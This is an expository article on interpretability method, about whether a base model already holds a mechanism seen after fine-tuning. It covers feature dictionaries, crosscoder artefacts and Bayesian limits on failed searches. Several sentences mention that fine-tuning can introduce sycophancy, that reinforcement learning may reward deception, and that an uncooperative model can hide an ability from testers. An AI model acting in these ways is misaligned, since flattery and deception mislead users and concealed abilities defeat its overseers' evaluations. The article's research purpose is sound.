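# Establishing that a base language model lacks a mechanism found after fine-tuning

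## What does it mean for a base model to lack a mechanism?

A large language model acquires its abilities in two phases. During pretraining, a developer trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. During post-training, or fine-tuning, the developer trains the same network further so that it answers questions, follows instructions, refuses some requests or works through problems at length. When researchers find the mechanism behind one of these behaviours in a fine-tuned model, fine-tuning may have built it, or the base model may already have had it. Researchers can easily claim that the base model lacked the mechanism without specifying exactly what was absent.

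Post-training usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training shifts it towards answers that people or other models rank above the alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, often a mathematical or programming problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Many reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get their habits from this stage. Each stage adjusts the weights (the numbers that pretraining set), so a mechanism found afterwards could have originated in either pretraining or post-training.

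### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

The network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads. Activations change with every text, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Most current language models are transformers, in which the activations at each token form a running total called the residual stream. Each layer reads this total and adds the outputs of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at each token separately.

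A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a fixed way of moving through that space. A concept corresponds to a direction if the concept is more strongly present the further an activation lies along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, reports that this is true of some concepts, but not all.

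A mechanism here means the internal parts of a model, and the connections between them, that causally produce a behaviour. Researchers usually describe one as a circuit, which is a set of components, such as attention heads, and the paths along which information flows between them. These descriptions are rarely complete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, so a researcher who looks for a known circuit in a base model is looking for only part of the mechanism.

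Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations while the model runs. They often compute it by taking the average activation on texts that show a behaviour, subtracting the average on texts that do not, and multiplying the difference by a chosen strength. If adding the vector produces the behaviour, that direction has some causal influence on it, though the rest of the mechanism may remain unknown.

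A feature dictionary expresses each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns the list from the model's activations. Each entry, or latent, is a direction, and many latents respond to a theme a person can recognise. A crosscoder learns one shared list for two models and gives each latent a direction in each model.

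Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another run or another model and measures how the output changes. Ablation removes or neutralises a component. If the behaviour degrades, it depended on that component.

### Four claims of absence

Take an invented example, a fine-tuned model that checks its own arithmetic. When it has written that 17 + 26 = 53, it goes on to write that this is wrong and that the answer is 43. Researchers trace the behaviour to components that compute the correct sum, others that compare it with the written number and add an "error" direction to the residual stream when the two differ, and later ones that read this direction and make a correcting phrase more likely. Somebody then reports that the base model lacks all this. The report could mean any of the following:

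- The base model does not show the behaviour. After the same wrong sum, it carries on as if the sum were right.
- The base model does not represent the concept. Nothing in its activations separates a wrong sum from a right one.
- The base model has the parts but not the connection. Its activations register the error and it can produce correcting phrases, but the error signal never reaches the components that produce them.
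- The base model cannot be brought to the behaviour unless someone teaches it. No prompt, no number of attempts and no adjustment to its activations makes it correct the sum. Only further training on the skill does.

The claim about behaviour can be true while the other three are false. Books and web pages seldom correct their own sums, so a good predictor of text will continue "17 + 26 = 53" with, say, a receipt that totals 53. If the same sum appears at the bottom of a page of homework, under several answers that a teacher has corrected, the likely continuation is a correction, and the base model writes one. If researchers also find that the same error direction drives this correction, then the base model already had the concept and the connection, and nobody had to teach it anything. It didn't correct the sum after the ordinary prompt because corrections seldom follow such prompts.

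One of the other claims can also be true while another is false. A base model with no error signal might still show the behaviour if a prompt led it to write the addition out again, column by column, and compare the two totals. That process would have little in common with the fine-tuned model's. A base model may also have the signal but not use it, as with backtracking, in which a reasoning model drops one line of attack for another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a direction found in the base model that triggers backtracking only in the reasoning model.

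The four claims do not run neatly from weak to strong. If a model cannot be made to show a behaviour, it certainly does not show it, but few other inferences between the claims are safe. Claiming that the model lacks the connection even presupposes that it has the concept, since a connection can only be missing between parts that exist.

Something close to having the parts without the connection occurs in real models, although the example here comes from instruction-tuned models, not base models. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on short word problems with planted mistakes. All four completed the bare equations correctly every time. Yet when a problem contained the same wrong number twice (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples), they mostly failed to notice, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B averaged about 12% accuracy. They seem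 to fail because attention heads in the lower and middle layers compare the two written numbers digit by digit, while the correct sum becomes readable only in higher layers, after the comparison.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then made the connection by hand, copying the activation from layer 22, where the correct sum was available, and adding it to the residual stream at layer 1. Accuracy on the doubled errors improved by around 81%, with no training. This could be described as bringing out an ability the model already had or as supplying the piece it lacked. Studying the result more closely can't settle which description is right, because that depends on what "having the ability" means.

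### When are two mechanisms the same?

Except for the claim about behaviour, each claim of absence depends on how similar something in the base model must be to count as the same concept, the same parts or the same connection. A very loose or very strict standard can settle the question without an experiment. If the arithmetic checker is defined as "some direction related to doubt", the base model almost certainly has it, because expressions of doubt are common in pretraining text. If it is defined as "these exact weights", the base model lacks it, because fine-tuning has changed the weights.

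*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether mechanistic explanations are unique, splits each explanation into a *what* (the algorithm) and a *where* (how the network's components carry it out). A base model and its fine-tuned version can use the same algorithm but carry it out in different components.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formally defines two descriptions of an algorithm as equivalent when every network that implements one also implements the other. How strict this definition is depends on how detailed the descriptions are and how freely one may match their steps to parts of a network. At one extreme, the description is the complete circuit and only one matching is allowed, so only networks with identical weights qualify. At the other, the description is a single box that turns inputs into outputs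 and every matching is allowed, so any circuit with the right outputs qualifies.

Sun and Toneva's experiments also include an intermediate case. They built small transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using six different algorithms. Four of these sort the list first. One of the four then checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The remaining two algorithms look for duplicates by counting. On a score of how hard it is to tell implementations apart by their internal representations, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves, against 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Suppose that a base model checked for alternation and its fine-tuned descendant checked the gaps. Whether fine-tuning created a new mechanism would depend on the level of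 description: both models sort the list and then inspect it, but they inspect it differently. The score measures how similar the implementations are, but someone still has to decide how similar they must be to count as the same mechanism.

The search method can also introduce looseness, which is harder to notice there. A standard test of whether a network implements an algorithm first maps the network's activations onto the algorithm's variables. It then replaces the activations for one variable with those from a different input, and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network maps onto any algorithm. In one experiment, they used untrained language models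 with random weights and a task that requires completing "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Their maps passed the test 100% of the time. A search with maps this flexible would find the arithmetic checker in any base model, and even in an untrained network.

A strict definition of a mechanism misleads in the opposite direction, by counting unimportant differences as new mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the same name-completion task. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point needed two each, and all six models were about 99% accurate or better. Under a stricter threshold for what counts as carrying the answer, the number in one language model went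 from two to three and back again over the second half of its training, while its accuracy did not change. If the mechanism is defined as that set of heads, then ordinary training keeps creating and destroying mechanisms with no visible effect. A difference of this kind between a base model and its fine-tuned descendant would therefore be weak evidence that fine-tuning had introduced anything of interest. Barez and colleagues add that the direction for a feature can rotate during fine-tuning, so a method that relies on the old direction may register a familiar concept as new.

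Anyone claiming that a mechanism is new therefore needs to specify a level of description between these extremes. For the arithmetic checker, a researcher might define the mechanism as a signal in the middle layers that a linear map can read, that separates wrong sums from right ones on problems outside the search data, and that makes a correction more likely when strengthened. An experiment can then provide evidence about whether the base model contains such a signal.

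Researchers also have to fix the level of description before the search begins. Otherwise, someone who finds a vaguely similar direction but no exact match could loosen the description to claim that the mechanism was reused, or tighten it to claim, from the same data, that the mechanism is new.

However, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning a very simple two-layer network can add a neuron for a feature that pretraining never involved, while leaving the earlier features intact. The number of examples needed does not grow with the number of features already learned. These networks are much simpler than language models, but the proof shows that fine-tuning is not limited in principle to rearranging what pretraining learned.

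### Why the answer matters

Studying a model's internals is slow, and many models may be fine-tuned from one base model. If fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model learned in pretraining, a catalogue of the base model's representations would cover much of what the fine-tuned models contain, though it would not show which representations fine-tuning will connect. If fine-tuning builds new mechanisms, the catalogue would miss the ones behind the new behaviours.

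Some of those behaviours are the ones safety researchers most want to understand. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) mention sycophancy, which fine-tuning often introduces, and the possibility that reinforcement learning on long tasks will reward deception. They study what fine-tuning changes inside a model, which is called model diffing, and they expect those changes to be limited because fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than pretraining. Earlier studies had suggested that fine-tuning mainly shifts and repurposes existing capabilities, but Minder and colleagues judged that conclusive evidence for this was still missing.

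## Why is a failed search weaker evidence than a successful one?

Once a researcher has settled on a definition of the arithmetic checker, one success is enough to show that the base model has it. The researcher only needs to find one layer and one direction where the signal separates wrong sums from right ones, and where strengthening it makes a correction more likely. To show that the base model lacks the checker, the researcher would have to rule out every prompt, layer and direction, and every encoding of the signal that the definition allows, which no number of failed attempts can do.

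Strictly speaking, a failed search shows only that the mechanism isn't where the researcher looked, and nobody can test every combination of direction, layer, strength and prompt. Trying one direction in each of 32 layers, at ten strengths and on 100 prompts, takes 32,000 runs, and a space of several thousand dimensions has infinitely many other directions.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports an experiment on small transformers trained on artificial sequences that combined a function with a language. The experiment altered the activations at a suffix that the sequences shared. In one model the alterations worked, which suggests that it stores each function once and reuses it across languages. A second model, with dense attention, predicted the sequences about as well, but the same alterations had much less effect. The paper concludes that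 this model has no reusable representation at the suffix, but leaves open whether it has one elsewhere.

People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities have the same difficulty. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that an uncooperative model with an ability can behave exactly like a model without it. A base model has no reason to conceal an ability, but the ability may still not show, because the model continues text rather than doing its best at a task. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about capabilities that doesn't specify how the testers tried to bring them out is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

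### When a failure does count

A failed search is weak evidence of absence if it had little chance of finding the thing even if it existed. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100, which left a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

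At the conventional significance threshold, a trial of two identical treatments also has about a 5% chance of a significant result. This trial was therefore about as likely to find nothing if the difference existed as if it didn't, so its failure was no evidence either way.

Most failed searches are some evidence that the thing sought is absent. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) describes someone who looks for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and finds none. Tracks are likelier if a bear has visited than if none has, so their absence makes a visit less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the general argument in a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib. The probability that something exists, as judged before a search, is a weighted average of its probability after a success and its probability after a failure, so if a success would raise it, a failure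 has to lower it.

How much a failed search lowers the probability that a mechanism exists depends on how likely the search was to find it if it were there. Fossils form so rarely that failing to find an intermediate species is very weak evidence that the species never existed. Stephens adds that background knowledge can cancel the evidence. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is no evidence about whether bears have been there. Failing to find the arithmetic checker with an ordinary prompt is also close to no evidence, because the base model would probably leave "17 + 26 = 53" uncorrected whether or not it detected the error.

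A failed search is stronger evidence when the search is close to exhaustive. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, discuss a railway timetable that doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops. We can safely infer that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. A newspaper archive that never mentions a secret treaty is much weaker evidence that there was no treaty. In a base model, a researcher can ablate every attention head in turn, though this would miss a mechanism that survives the loss of any one head. Researchers can't test every prompt or direction, so failing to find a mechanism that way is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

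### Working out the probabilities

Two properties of a test determine how far its result should change anyone's mind. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects a mechanism that is present, and its false positive rate is the probability that it reports one that is absent. The remaining ingredient is the prior, the probability of presence before the test. If *h* is the prior, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

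- probability of presence after a detection = *hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*)
- probability of absence after a failure = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *s*))

Suppose 100 of 200 base models have the mechanism, giving a prior of 0.5, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The test detects the mechanism in 60 of the 100 models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5 of the 100 that don't. Of the 65 detections, 60 are correct, so a detection raises the probability of presence to 0.92. The test finds nothing in the other 135 models, but 40 of these have the mechanism, so a failed search raises the probability of absence only to 0.70.

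With a more sensitive test the gap closes:

| Sensitivity | Presence, after a detection | Absence, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A failed search can be stronger evidence than a successful one. Hahn and colleagues show that, at a prior of 0.5 and for any test better than chance, a detection is stronger evidence only if the test is more likely to give a negative result when the mechanism is absent than a positive result when it is present. If the opposite is true, a failure is stronger evidence. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.2, the probability that the mechanism is present after a detection is 0.83, and the probability that it is absent after a failure is 0.99.

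The main problem with base models is that nobody knows the test's sensitivity. If it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95, a detection puts the probability that the mechanism is present between 0.80 and 0.95, which supports a claim of presence reasonably well across the whole range. A failed search puts the probability that the mechanism is absent between 0.54, barely better than a coin toss, and 0.95. Someone who considers all sensitivities from 0.2 to 0.95 equally likely should use the average, 0.575, which gives a 0.69 probability of absence. Only someone who has shown that the test's sensitivity is 0.95 can claim a 0.95 probability of absence.

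Uncertainty about the false positive rate would weaken detections in the same way, but researchers can usually estimate that rate more easily than sensitivity. They can run the test on a network known to lack the mechanism, such as an untrained one with random weights. To estimate sensitivity, they need a base model known to have the mechanism in the form pretraining would give it, but whether base models have it is disputed.

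Some evidence also suggests that a test's sensitivity depends heavily on its details, at least for behaviour. *Frontier Lag* cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks in which models act as agents. In that work, changing how testers elicited the behaviour affected the results much more than changing the version of the model. If that also holds for base models, a single prompting method could have almost any sensitivity in the table.

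### Several failures with the same blind spot

Several weak tests can together give strong evidence that a base model lacks a mechanism, if their errors are independent. Suppose five such tests each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If all five fail to find the mechanism, the probability that it is absent rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

The calculation fails if the tests tend to miss the same things. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the mechanism, if present, takes a form that none of the five tests can detect, and that the tests are otherwise independent. Each test still has an overall sensitivity of 0.6, but five failures now raise the probability of absence to only about 0.72, compared with 0.70 after one. Even an unlimited number of such tests with no false positives could not raise the probability above 0.77, because they could never rule out the form they cannot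 detect.

Tests of base models often miss the same things because researchers build them from the same materials. For example, a researcher might take the error direction from the fine-tuned model, then check whether it separates right from wrong sums in the base model, whether adding it produces corrections, and whether removing it prevents them. If fine-tuning has rotated the direction, as Barez and colleagues warn it can, all three tests may fail for that reason, even if the base model has the same signal along a different direction.

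Two searches that use the same method can fail in the same way. Researchers had interpreted some crosscoder latents as new concepts because the latents had a direction in the fine-tuned model and none in the base model. Minder and colleagues showed that the usual training penalty, which grows with the length of each direction, can shrink the base model's direction to zero even when the concept is present in the base model's activations. They saw similar effects in crosscoders that another team had trained independently with the same kind of penalty. A second team that repeated the original analysis could easily have concluded, again wrongly, that those concepts were absent. Supporting the claim of absence required a crosscoder with a different penalty, or a different method.

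Even when tests are independent, counting failures can mislead. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, given to patients after a heart attack. Only five trials showed a statistically significant effect, but most of the 24 were too small to detect a worthwhile benefit, and the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. If the drugs had done nothing, about one trial should have reached significance by chance, so the five successes were stronger evidence than the 19 failures. The same could be true of a base model in which most searches fail and a few succeed.

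### What 300 samples without a hit can rule out

When a search consists of sampling a model's outputs, it is easy to calculate how strong the evidence from a failed search is. For example, a researcher might give the base model prompts that contain wrong sums, sample 300 continuations, and find no corrections. If the model corrects sums at a rate *p* and the samples are independent, the probability of seeing no corrections is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%.

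By the rule of three, if there are no hits in *n* samples, the upper 95% limit on the hit rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and gave it for samples larger than 30. For smaller samples, one can use the exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). With 300 samples, the exact limit is 0.99% and the rule of three gives 1%.

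A limit of 1% still allows the behaviour to occur occasionally. A base model that corrected one sum in a thousand would produce no corrections in 300 samples about 74% of the time. Such a rate may not matter for a behaviour that a user meets once in a conversation, but it matters when asking what fine-tuning created, because a behaviour that the base model shows once in a thousand attempts existed before fine-tuning.

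The limit also holds only if the researcher recognises every hit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives advice on interpreting drug trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a result of zero events. If an automatic grader detects only half of the base model's corrections (for example, because the others appear as crossed-out lines in a transcript), then 300 samples with no recorded hit put an upper limit of about 2%, not 1%, on the true rate.

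Most importantly, the limit covers only the kind of prompt that the researcher sampled. Three hundred continuations of one prompt limit the rate on that prompt alone. If the researcher instead draws 300 prompts at random from web pages, the limit applies to the average rate on web pages, and the base model could still correct every sum at the bottom of a marked page of homework if such pages are rare enough. More samples of the same kind would lower the limit but not extend it to other kinds of prompt. The limit also can't show whether the base model contains an error signal that it doesn't act on.

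### Should researchers presume that fine-tuning reuses what is there?

The calculations so far used a prior probability of 0.5 that the mechanism is present in the base model. Many researchers would start higher, because they expect fine-tuning mostly to reuse what the base model learned. When a test is weak, the prior can determine the conclusion. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a failed search gives a probability of absence of only 0.37 if the prior is 0.8, but 0.90 if the prior is 0.2. Two people who agree about everything in an experiment could therefore disagree about whether the mechanism is new.

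The main argument for a high prior is Minder and colleagues' argument from computation, and its premise is right for many models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, lists 5,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for post-training, about 0.2% of the 2.788 million total.

It is less safe for newer models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open family of language models, states that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days and the first round of post-training about nine. The developers later continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, which alone used roughly 11% of the processor time reported for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which announces a coding model built on another company's open model, attributes 85% of the compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. Some of that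 additional training may resemble pretraining more than fine-tuning, but the developer clearly did much more than adjust a finished model.

The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is an imperfect guide to whether a mechanism is new. A small mechanism may need little training, and the proof about two-layer networks showed that fine-tuning can add a feature with little computation in a simple case. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) reports an experiment closer to real models, in which training got a pretrained model to carry out a procedure step by step. The model predicted the intermediate states and continued past the state where it was supposed to stop, which a model that had only memorised final answers could not do. This shows that later training can install a procedure, but the evidence is limited because the experiment supervised every step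 and changed the architecture so that one block of the network ran repeatedly, and ordinary fine-tuning usually does neither.

The pretraining data provide a better argument for reuse. The last stages of Olmo 3's pretraining included 100 billion tokens rich in math problems, code, questions with answers and examples of following instructions. The developers wanted post-training to be able to bring out skills such as extended reasoning easily from the base model. It should not be surprising to find a related mechanism in a base model already trained on this kind of material.

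Minder and colleagues found the track record of earlier studies inconclusive, partly because much of this work examined narrow changes with improvised methods or used toy models. Researchers could also distort the record by treating detections as settled and failed searches as inconclusive. Suppose that half of 100 mechanisms are new, and that a test for whether a mechanism was already in the base model has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The test would report about 32 mechanisms as already present and find nothing for the other 68. Every settled case would then count as reuse, even though half the mechanisms are new.

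It is therefore fair to start by presuming that reuse is probable, if the reasons for doing so are independent of the case at hand and a sensitive enough test could overturn the presumption. If the prior probability of reuse is 0.8, failing to find the mechanism with a test of sensitivity 0.95 still raises the probability that it is absent from 0.2 to 0.83. The reasoning becomes circular when someone treats a failure to prove novelty as proof of reuse, then counts the case as further evidence for the presumption.

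The prior should depend on the mechanism. A base model very probably represents doubt, but it is much less likely to have a mechanism that responds to a marker for the start of a user's turn if that marker never appeared in pretraining. A prior of 0.5 isn't neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that when a study records no events, different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. It recommends using all the available information openly, and being "candid" rather than "conservative". Anyone claiming that a base model lacks a mechanism should therefore publish the prior and the reasons for it alongside the estimated sensitivity, so that readers with a different prior can redo the calculation.

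## Can a feature dictionary show that a concept is new?

A feature dictionary can't reliably show that a concept is new, because its list of latents is incomplete. The dictionary replaces infinitely many directions with a finite list that a researcher can search in full. If the fine-tuned model's list has an entry for arithmetic errors and the base model's list has none, the concept looks new, but the base model's dictionary may have missed it. In the best-studied comparison of a base model with its chat version, flaws in the dictionary produced about two thirds of the apparently new concepts.

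### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes one of the model's activations and computes a strength for every latent, and most of these strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts so that the sum comes close to the original activation while few latents are active. Some designs limit the number of active latents with an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the strengths. Others, called TopK, keep only the *k* strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero.

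Training therefore favours a low average error, whether or not the dictionary covers every concept. A latent for a rare concept barely changes the average, so a dictionary of limited size will mostly cover more common ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's chat models, and found that the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary had to be before it was likely to include a latent for it. The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million entries, had latents for only about 60% of them.

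The borough figure gives a rough estimate of the dictionary's sensitivity, because the model clearly knew every borough and so each missing latent was a failure of the dictionary. At a sensitivity of 0.6, a missing latent raises the probability that the model lacks the concept from 0.5 to only 0.70. The increase would be smaller for concepts rarer than London boroughs.

A dictionary may also cover a concept without giving it a latent of its own. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two ways this happens. A larger dictionary can split one general latent into several specific ones. It can also keep the general latent but leave it inactive wherever a specific one applies (absorption), so that a latent for words starting with L does not respond to "lion".

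One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to errors in computer code, such as division by zero, misspelt variable names and false assertions like 1 == 2. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened it, the model reported an error in code that had none. But the latent did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Someone who searched for an error signal in English prose by testing only this latent could have concluded that the model had none, even though a different latent might have carried one.

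A dictionary can also miss a concept because it describes only one layer. In the word-problem models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, the correct sum became readable only in the higher layers, so a dictionary trained on a lower layer could not have listed it. A dictionary trained only on web pages will have few latents for what happens at the marker that opens a user's turn. Because every latent is a direction, a concept stored in some other form, such as a position around a circle, may show up as several latents with no obvious connection. Anything the latents fail to capture stays in the reconstruction error and does not appear in the list. Transcoders, the related dictionaries used in a study of how models detect injected concepts, can have the same gaps.

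### Two dictionaries of one model disagree

If a researcher trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, many latents would have no counterpart in the other dictionary even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same text, in the same order, and varied only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximize their similarity, and counted a latent as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

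Smaller dictionaries trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on that model, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one dictionary. Longer training increased the overlap, and dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Enlarging the dictionary reduced the overlap, which is a problem because rare concepts need large dictionaries. Many of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner under another seed responded to odd characters inside longer words.

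If a search for a matching latent has a sensitivity of 0.3, finding no match raises the probability that the base model lacks the concept from 0.5 to only 0.59, which is hardly worth reporting.

However, counting matched latents may exaggerate how much two dictionaries differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents which reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The other latents mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, and each has little effect by itself. But they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear across seeds, and each seed divides these subspaces differently. An unmatched latent may therefore represent something that the other dictionary captures along different axes. Comparing whole subspaces could reveal matches that comparing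 single latents would miss.

Nobody has yet produced a complete list of features for a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, because of present-day needs such as investigating misaligned behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for reading a model's own neurons instead of a learned list, because they find neurons sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Using neurons would remove the dependence on seeds, since a base model and its fine-tuned version normally have the same neurons. A researcher would still have to work out whether a neuron does the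 same job in both.

### One dictionary for two models

Another way to avoid the disagreement between seeds is to apply a single dictionary to both models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) does this with Gemma 3 1B IT, which it calls the base model although it is already instruction-tuned. After further training on 2,000 examples of logical inference, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the latent strengths that a frozen dictionary computed from them had a similarity of only 0.557.

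Chopra takes the gap as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the representation, but some of the gap may come from the measurement. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length, and in this dictionary a latent drops to zero when its input falls below a threshold. A moderate shift could therefore switch many latents on or off without creating or destroying any concept.

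A crosscoder learns from both models at once. On each token, the encoder combines the two models' activations to compute one strength *f* for each latent. The decoder then uses the same strengths for two reconstructions, with a separate direction *d* for each model:

- base reconstruction = sum over latents of *f* × *d*(base), plus a constant vector
- chat reconstruction = sum over latents of *f* × *d*(chat), plus a constant vector

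Suppose one latent is active on wrong sums. If the base model's activations also contain an error signal there, giving the latent a base direction of suitable length would reduce the reconstruction error. A base direction of length zero therefore seems to mean that the base model had no such signal to reconstruct. Anthropic researchers, who introduced the crosscoder in 2024, used zero-length base directions to identify concepts that might be new to the fine-tuned model.

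The usual measure is the relative norm, where the norm ‖*d*‖ is the length of a direction:

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖*d*(chat)‖ − ‖*d*(base)‖) / the larger of the two)

A value of 0.5 means the directions are equally long, and 1 means the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores 0.9 or more, so its base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

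### How a shared concept comes to look new

The first crosscoders used an L1 penalty equal to each latent's strength multiplied by the sum of its two lengths. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty makes a shared concept look new, which they call Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak base direction altogether. For example, the error signal might have size 10 in the chat model and 4 in the base model, along the same direction. The latent's strength is fixed at 1 for simplicity, and the training loss is the squared error plus 10 for each unit of length.

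| Length given to the direction | Loss for the base model | Loss for the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 + 0 = 16 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| 2 | 4 + 20 = 24 | 64 + 20 = 84 |
| 4 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 36 + 40 = 76 |
| 5 | 1 + 50 = 51 | 25 + 50 = 75 |
| 10 | 36 + 100 = 136 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

The loss is lowest with a length of 5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm is therefore 1, which marks the latent as chat-only, although the base model has a signal 40% as strong. That signal remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

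Latent Decoupling can happen even when the signal is equally strong in both models. Suppose, for example, that a signal for wrong sums occurs in both models on a marked page of homework, only in the chat model on a user's message, and only in the base model on an old account book. Whenever the signal occurs, it has size 5 and lies along the same unit vector. The clearest description uses three latents: a shared one for the homework, a chat-only one for the message and a base-only one for the account book.

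The crosscoder can reconstruct everything equally well with two latents, a chat-only one that covers the homework and the message, and a base-only one that covers the homework and the account book. On the homework page, the penalty is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 with one shared latent and 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10 with two separate latents. The other texts add 5 each in either case, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. If training produces the two separate latents, the error concept looks new in the chat model even though the base model has an identical signal on the homework page.

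Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in a real crosscoder, each made up of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. Fine-tuning seems to have changed when these concepts are active but not how the model represents them.

### Latent Scaling

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues ignore the base direction that the crosscoder learned and ask how much of the chat direction is present in the base model's activations. Let *fᵢ* be the latent's strength on token *i*, *d* its chat direction and *yᵢ* the base model's activation. The method finds the multiplier β that makes the scaled latent fit the activations best, by minimising

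Σ ‖β*fᵢd* − *yᵢ*‖²

Expanding the square gives β²‖*d*‖²Σ*fᵢ*² − 2βΣ*fᵢ*(*d*·*yᵢ*), plus a term that does not contain β. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to β equals zero:

β = Σ*fᵢ*(*d*·*yᵢ*) / (‖*d*‖²Σ*fᵢ*²)

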